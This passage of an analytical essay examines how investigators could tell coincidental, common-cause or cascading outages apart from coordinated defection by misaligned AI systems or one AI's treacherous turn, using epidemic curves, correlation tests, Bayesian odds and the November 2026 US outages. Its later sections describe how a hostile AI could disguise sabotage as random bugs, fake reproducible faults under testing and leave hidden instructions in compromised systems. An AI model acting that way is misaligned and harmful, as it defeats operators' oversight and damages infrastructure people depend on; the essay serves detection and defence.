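A dependency map can show where other safeguards would help, though it doesn't prevent failures itself. For example, a broker might discover that its main model and its backup run in the same data centre. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers recommend mapping dependencies beyond direct suppliers. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, also wants stress tests to make sure the failure of one component doesn't cause a wider outage. Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, is an executive at Exiger, which sells software for tracing supply chains.

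One company's map can't show how many competitors use the same data centre, so a regulator or insurer would have to combine maps from many companies. A similar combined map might have shown hedge funds in 2007 how much their positions overlapped. Companies would have to disclose commercial secrets, and attackers who stole the combined map could learn where to do the most damage. The map would also not show similar errors in models that have no supplier in common.

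Maps of the causal links between risks may become more useful for preventing cascades. Cueto cites research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics in which the 100 largest American companies reported 24% more of these links than in 2019, partly because of AI. Some of the increase may be due to companies describing the links better.

### Limits on what systems may do

Operators can also reduce the damage by giving each system less authority. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, considers a military in which autonomous systems have replaced most soldiers, so that one hacked or misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. Torges proposes borrowing the idea of containment from nuclear command, so that no single system can reach too much of the force and the systems don't all share one vulnerability.

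Commanders have a reason to adopt containment because it protects their own control. Torges expects more resistance to safeguards that constrain commanders themselves, such as requiring a second person's approval before an attack.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight for civilian infrastructure, matched to task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. They argue that AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent will struggle with cascades and crises beyond their training assumptions. Oversight also takes time, and an AI dispatcher that has to wait for approval may give its order too late to prevent a blackout.

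Limiting each system's authority is probably the most promising of these measures against coordinated defection, because a takeover would then need more systems to join. In the earlier game-theory example, the number of systems needed mattered more than the penalties did. But that was a simple model, and nobody has tested whether such limits would deter capable AI systems that were trying to coordinate.

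## How to tell simultaneous failure from one AI's treacherous turn

Most of these safeguards work against only some causes of failure, so people in an emergency have to judge the cause while the damage is still spreading. Suppose again that the freight, payment and power agents all fail on one morning. Three unrelated faults could have occurred close together by coincidence. The failures could have a common cause, or one could have led to the next in a cascade. The agents could have defected together, each expecting the others to. Or one misaligned AI could have broken into all three companies' systems and started giving their agents orders. That would be a treacherous turn by a single system, though each company would see only its own agents misbehaving.

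| Clue | Coincidence | Common cause | Cascade | Coordinated defection | One AI using compromised systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset times | No closer together than chance allows | Bunched after an update, date or event | In sequence, with a delay at each step | Bunched after a shared signal, or speeding up as others join | Whatever suits the AI |
| Affected lineages | Unrelated | Often the same model, supplier or training | Any | Misaligned systems, probably with similar training | Any it could break into |
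| Links between victims | None needed | A shared dependency or input | Each depends on an earlier victim | Messages, or news they all received | Traces of access from one source |
| Actions serve one end | No | Only by accident, or if training gave them the same goal | No | Partly, while their interests agree | Yes |
| Earlier concealment | No | No, though a flaw may go unnoticed | No | In many systems separately | In one system, plus hidden access to the rest |
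| Response to repair or isolation | Each repair works separately | Removing the shared fault helps everyone | Cutting links stops the spread | Each system stays hostile when isolated | Victims stop once cut off, unless the AI left instructions behind |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the explanations. Nobody has tested the predictions in the last two columns, because no case of either is known. Real events can also combine explanations, for example when a faulty update disables a few systems and the disruption spreads to others.

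### What the timing of failures can show

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when many people fall ill at once. They plot the number of new cases by the date symptoms began. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, if everyone caught the disease over a short time from one source, such as a meal, cases rise quickly, fall gradually and mostly begin within one incubation period (the time from exposure to first symptoms). If the disease spreads from person to person, the plot tends to show successively taller peaks, one incubation period apart. If a source keeps infecting people for weeks, cases rise more slowly and may plateau.

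The same reasoning could apply to software. If a faulty update reaches ten companies at 9:00 and takes 5 to 20 minutes to cause failures, they should all begin between 9:05 and 9:20. If instead each failure causes others about ten minutes later, they should come in waves at roughly 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30.

Investigators can also work backwards from the cases to estimate when exposure happened. In a CDC training example, an *E. coli* outbreak has its first case on 9 December, its peak on the 10th and its last case on the 13th. The incubation period is at least two days, usually about four and at most ten, so investigators subtract two days from the first case, four from the peak and ten from the last. This gives 7, 6 and 3 December, so they look for a source between the 3rd and the 7th. Dates far apart would mean either that the incubation period varies a great deal or that there was no single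 source.

Real curves are rarely this tidy. Waves can overlap, and a State of Oregon course on outbreaks lists "mixed" as a separate pattern. Researchers therefore use rules of thumb. *Emergence of New Norovirus Variants on Spring Cruise Ships* counted an outbreak as coming from a single source if its curve had a certain lopsided shape and its cases fell within 1.5 times the range of incubation periods.

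Contact records help when timing is ambiguous. *Estimating human-to-human transmissibility of hepatitis A virus in an outbreak* combined the dates on which 32 people at a Chinese elementary school fell ill with partial records of who had met whom, and estimated the probability that each person had infected each of the others. Even so, eleven of the cases had more than one suspected source and five had none.

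Genetic typing can show that a case isn't part of an outbreak. *Unrecognised Outbreak*, a study of a virus in a children's cancer unit, used it to exclude one patient but kept two whose strain differed from the main one by a single genetic letter. The equivalent for AI is a record of each system's lineage. The hospital's staff recognised the outbreak only when cases were already falling, and the study concludes that it was by then too late to intervene usefully.

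The method needs an onset time for every case and a known range of delays between exposure and symptoms. Onset times are hard to establish for software. If a cascade takes ten seconds per step and two companies' clocks differ by a minute, nobody can tell which failed first. The range of delays is even harder to establish, because a hidden flaw may cause trouble within minutes or only when something triggers it years later. If the flaw needs a trigger, the curve shows when the trigger occurred, not when the flaw was introduced. An AI that chooses when its victims fail has no incubation period, so it could produce any curve.

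### What correlations can show

Economists have argued for decades about whether financial crises spread between countries or whether the same shock hits them all. A common test is whether two stock markets are more correlated during a crisis than before it. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) showed that this test is biased, because correlations rise when markets become more volatile, even if the link between them hasn't changed.

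Suppose every movement in market A passes fully to market B, which also has movements of its own. If the variance of A's movements is 1 and the variance of B's own movements is 3, the correlation between the markets is 0.50. In a crisis, A's variance might rise to 9. The correlation then rises to 0.87, although B responds to A exactly as before. The correction is

adjusted correlation = ρ / √[1 + δ(1 − ρ²)]

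where ρ is the correlation during the crisis and δ is the proportional increase in A's variance. Here δ is 8, and the formula gives back 0.50.

After this correction, Forbes and Rigobon found almost no increase in correlations during the 1997 Asian crisis or the 1994 Mexican devaluation. The markets had been closely linked all along. But the correction is valid only if B doesn't affect A in return and nothing else moves both markets, and these are strong assumptions in a crisis.

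Forbes and Rigobon use "contagion" to mean that a link gets stronger after a shock. A cascade among AI agents could spread through links that already existed, so a finding of "no contagion" in this sense wouldn't rule out a cascade. Forbes's *The "Big C"* (2012) defines contagion as spillovers from extreme negative events, which is closer to a cascade.

The test needs measurements from the same systems in calm and troubled times, and knowledge of where the shock began. Total counts may not be enough. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) warns that contagion between firms can be real and still leave no identifiable trace in yearly bankruptcy totals, which omit the links between firms and the exact timing. *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) shows how to write common economic factors as a special case of contagion. If two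 explanations predict the same totals, collecting more totals won't separate them.

### Combining the clues

No single clue is likely to distinguish the two explanations, so investigators have to combine several. They can do this with Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds of one explanation against the other by how many times more likely each clue is under the first than under the second.

Suppose investigators think a technical common cause is 20 times as likely as a single hostile AI. They then find that the victims share no supplier, which they consider five times as likely if an AI is responsible than if there was a technical common cause. That reduces the odds to 4 to 1 for a common cause. They also notice that the failures all seem to serve one goal, such as moving computing equipment to the same place, and consider this ten times as likely with a hostile AI. The odds are now 2.5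 to 1 for the AI, a probability of 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two fairly strong clues can overturn a strong initial belief.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent under each explanation, and here they probably aren't. Most common-cause failures might be faulty updates, whose effects rarely look purposeful. But a faulty update usually comes from a shared supplier, and the investigators have already found no such supplier. The remaining common causes are mostly things like similar training, which could lead separately built agents to make the same mistake, such as hoarding the same equipment, and that can look like a plan.

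Suppose a purpose would be visible in half of all attacks by a single AI but in only 5% of common-cause failures. Seeing one would then multiply the odds of a single-AI attack by ten. If a purpose would be visible in 25% of common-cause failures without a shared supplier, this second clue would only double those odds, and a common cause would still be the better explanation.

| What the second clue adds after the first | Factor | Final odds | Probability of a single AI |
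|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (independent clues) | 10 | 2.5 to 1 for the AI | 71% |
| Some | 4 | Even | 50% |
| A little | 2 | 2 to 1 for a common cause | 33% |
| Nothing | 1 | 4 to 1 for a common cause | 20% |

The strength of the first clue, not finding a shared supplier, also depends on how well the investigators searched. This result can be five times as likely under the AI explanation only if a search would find an existing shared supplier at least 80% of the time. If poor records lower that chance to 50%, the result is at most twice as likely under the AI explanation. The final odds would then be no better than one to one, even if the clues were independent.

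Leaving out an explanation can also distort the result. If coordinated defection starts out as likely as a single AI's treacherous turn and fits both clues just as well, and the clues are independent, then these two explanations each have a probability of about 42% and a common cause has about 17%. The clues would be good evidence that the failure was deliberate, but they wouldn't help distinguish a single AI from coordinated defection.

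### The US outages of November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 gave Americans some practice at judging why many systems fail at once. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Many people online blamed AI agents. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes panic buying and widespread, unproven theories about hacking.

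| Service | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | A defect from July, extra traffic and lost server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Incompatible routers and a flood of messages |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Unspecified technology problem |
| Apple | 17 November | Faulty internal update |
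| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Maintenance, with patching blamed by the intelligence director |

The outages had mostly unrelated causes, and the number of reports exaggerated how much had gone wrong. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) gives a later total of 6.4 million reports for the week to 17 November. About 3.9 million of these, some 60%, concerned a single Microsoft outage. Walker counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, against a typical five. Two days later, when the count included more of the cluster, Gioino described the 30-day number as typical.

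Downdetector records slightly more than one large outage a week on average. If outages happened independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, a week with at least four would occur about every nine months, so the week with four needs no special explanation. But weeks with five or more would occur only about once every three and a half years, and Gioino reports two in the past year, one of them at Christmas. Large outages therefore seem to cluster somewhat more than chance predicts, perhaps because busy periods strain many services at once.

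A partial common cause is also plausible. AI tools had been finding software flaws much faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report, based on three anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress the rushed fixes were to blame. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive said much the same publicly. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

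The rush explains the outages at Microsoft and the FAA less well than some others, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's contractor was installing a router. If the rush had tripled the overall rate of large outages, there should have been about 14 in 30 days instead of the usual five or so. The rush probably contributed to the outages at the NSA and some banks, but that doesn't make all of the week's outages a single event.

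Two of the failures looked somewhat malicious while they were happening. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that each Microsoft server that failed passed its traffic to a healthy one, where the extra load set off the same defect. In under two hours, over four-fifths of the servers had stopped responding. Those that engineers brought back failed again immediately because of a backlog of waiting traffic, although an intruder breaking back in might have looked the same. The outage combined a common fault with a cascade, and it was hard to repair even though no one was interfering.

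Equipment at the FAA received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, much as it might in a deliberate attempt to overwhelm it. The problem spread to 17 of 22 regional control centres, and the network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). A week later, nobody could say whether a new router was faulty, tampered with or wrongly set up (Barmann, 2026, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). L3Harris did not announce an incompatibility until 30 November, 17 days after the failure. The router's maker had earlier said the device worked as the installer had configured it.

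Officials had to speak long before that. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on 17 November the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he had "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack". Giving a number was useful because 98% means odds of 49 to 1 against a cyberattack, and others can ask what evidence would change those odds. Two independent clues as strong as those in the worked case would have made the odds about even. No such clues appeared, because the victims had little in common and nobody gained anything obvious from lost email, grounded aircraft and delayed payments.

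*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports one real attack in those weeks, a breach of an unclassified CIA system. No public evidence connects it to the outages. Intrusions are common enough that anyone investigating two weeks of outages will probably find one, so finding one is weak evidence about what caused the other failures.

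The week is good evidence of how people react to a cluster of failures, but it reveals little about how well they would handle the harder diagnoses, because nobody had to distinguish one hostile AI from several. The public also had to rely on the companies' own accounts, and a company that had been attacked might prefer to call it a bug.

### One hidden agent or many defectors

Coordinated defection and a single hidden AI would both involve purposeful damage, earlier deception and resistance to repair. A lack of messages between systems doesn't rule out either one, because systems can defect together without communicating, and a single AI could leave instructions in each compromised system and then stop sending messages.

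Signs of intrusion would be the best evidence. The payment company, for example, might have kept a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the running model still matches the fingerprint and the logs contain no outside instructions, the model probably acted against its operators on its own. If someone has changed the file or logged in with stolen credentials, a single intruder becomes more likely. The evidence is weaker if the intruder could also have changed the logs.

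Engineers could also cut all of the freight agents' connections. If the agents then fall idle, something outside was probably directing them. If they keep pursuing the same end and adapt to new obstacles, they probably have that aim themselves. Simple stored instructions could also keep them going, but would cope badly with surprises.

Investigators could also look for conflict among the AI systems. Systems that defected independently may have different goals, so they might compete for the same computers, or one might accept a reward for exposing the others. Systems controlled by a single AI would have no reason to bargain separately, though that AI could fake a conflict if it knew people were looking for one.

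The question of whether one AI or many defected sometimes has no useful answer. If a thousand copies of one model defect for the same reason, people can call them one AI or a thousand. The systems are even harder to count in Wei Dai's scenario, in which AI systems merge until one controls everything. It matters more to engineers whether disabling one computer or account would stop the rest. It might if a single AI controls them all, but not if each copy acts on its own.

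Human behaviour may also obscure the cause. *What failure looks like* suggests that the collapse could resemble an ordinary conflict, because many people may sympathise with the AI systems. Finding a human accomplice therefore wouldn't show that a human was in charge.

### An agent that imitates malfunction

A hostile AI that understood these tests would try to make its attacks look like independent failures. It could spread them over several weeks, give each victim a different fault and let some repairs succeed. Each company would then find a plausible bug and close its investigation.

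An AI can weaken this evidence by making its attack look like a common-cause failure. In the worked case, a purpose was visible in half of attacks by a single AI and 5% of common-cause failures, so seeing one multiplied the odds of an attack by ten. If the AI disguises itself so well that a purpose is visible in only 10% of its attacks, seeing one still doubles the odds. Not seeing one leaves them almost unchanged, since that happens in 90% of attacks and 95% of common-cause failures. Investigators who expect a skilled imitator therefore shouldn't be much reassured by failures that look random.

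However, keeping up a disguise makes it harder for the AI to win. It has to limit itself to damage that a bug could plausibly do, and it may have to give up equipment it had taken when engineers repair the supposed fault. Waiting also gives people time to compare cases. An AI that needs to win quickly can't accept many of these drawbacks, so perfect imitation is more worrying in a slow campaign than in a sudden collapse.

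Engineers can try to reproduce the failure by running the same version of the system on isolated machines with the same inputs. A real bug will often appear again. If it doesn't, engineers have reason to suspect sabotage but no proof of it. Microsoft's July defect was a real bug, but the company's load tests missed it because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores. A misaligned system that recognised the test could also reproduce the supposed bug on purpose to make the failure look like an accident.

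The better evidence comes from records the AI didn't know anyone was keeping, such as a data centre's overnight electricity readings or a bank's own copy of its payments. Each additional independent record makes it harder for a false explanation to fit them all.

### Acting before the cause is clear

The right response depends on the explanation. If the failures are a coincidence, each company should repair its own fault, and a general shutdown would only add to the damage. If they have a common cause, people should withdraw the shared component and warn its other users. If they are a cascade, people should first cut the links that carry the failure and then restart systems gradually, so that a backlog doesn't bring them down again.

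If systems have defected together, operators need to isolate every system that might share the fault, including those still behaving well, and stop relying on similar models as monitors. If one hidden AI is responsible, they should find where it runs, block its access everywhere at about the same time, and replace passwords and other credentials. Restoring last week's software works well after a bad update, but it could be useless against a hidden AI that still has the passwords or was already there last week.

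People can start responding before they are sure of the cause. Suppose that cutting outside access costs $1 billion if there is no hostile AI, while leaving it open costs $10 billion if there is one. Cutting access is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a hostile AI is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the worked case, that probability began at just under 5% and reached 20% even when the second clue added nothing. So how much the clues depend on each other changes which explanation is more likely, but in this example it doesn't change what to do first. If cutting access would also switch off hospitals or a power grid, the threshold would be much higher.

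The FAA case also shows that isolation can work without a diagnosis. Blocking two sites stabilised the network more than two weeks before L3Harris announced a cause. But engineers should save memory and logs before they wipe or restart anything, since a hurried repair can destroy the evidence they need to judge whether to expect another attack.

Most of the necessary records have to exist before the emergency. Each operator would need to know which base model and version its agents ran on, who supplied them, when they last changed and what they had permission to do. Logs of messages, logins and actions would need accurate times from a common clock, and the agents must be unable to alter the logs. Developers would need to store fingerprints and clean copies of their models offline. Somebody would also need to have recorded how often ordinary failures happen, because otherwise nobody could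 tell whether ten in a day is unusual.

The public has little of this information even for conventional software. Gioino notes that no American agency publishes a running count of outages, and that Downdetector doesn't identify their causes. Its reports also show where people noticed the harm, which may not be where the fault was. When Chase had its software bug, Wells Fargo customers couldn't get to their money either. News reports also differ on timing. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date Microsoft's outage to 11 November, while Gioino dates it to the 12th and 13th. A one-day error hardly matters when the failures are spread over a week, but it would make the order of events impossible to recover if they had all begun within an hour.
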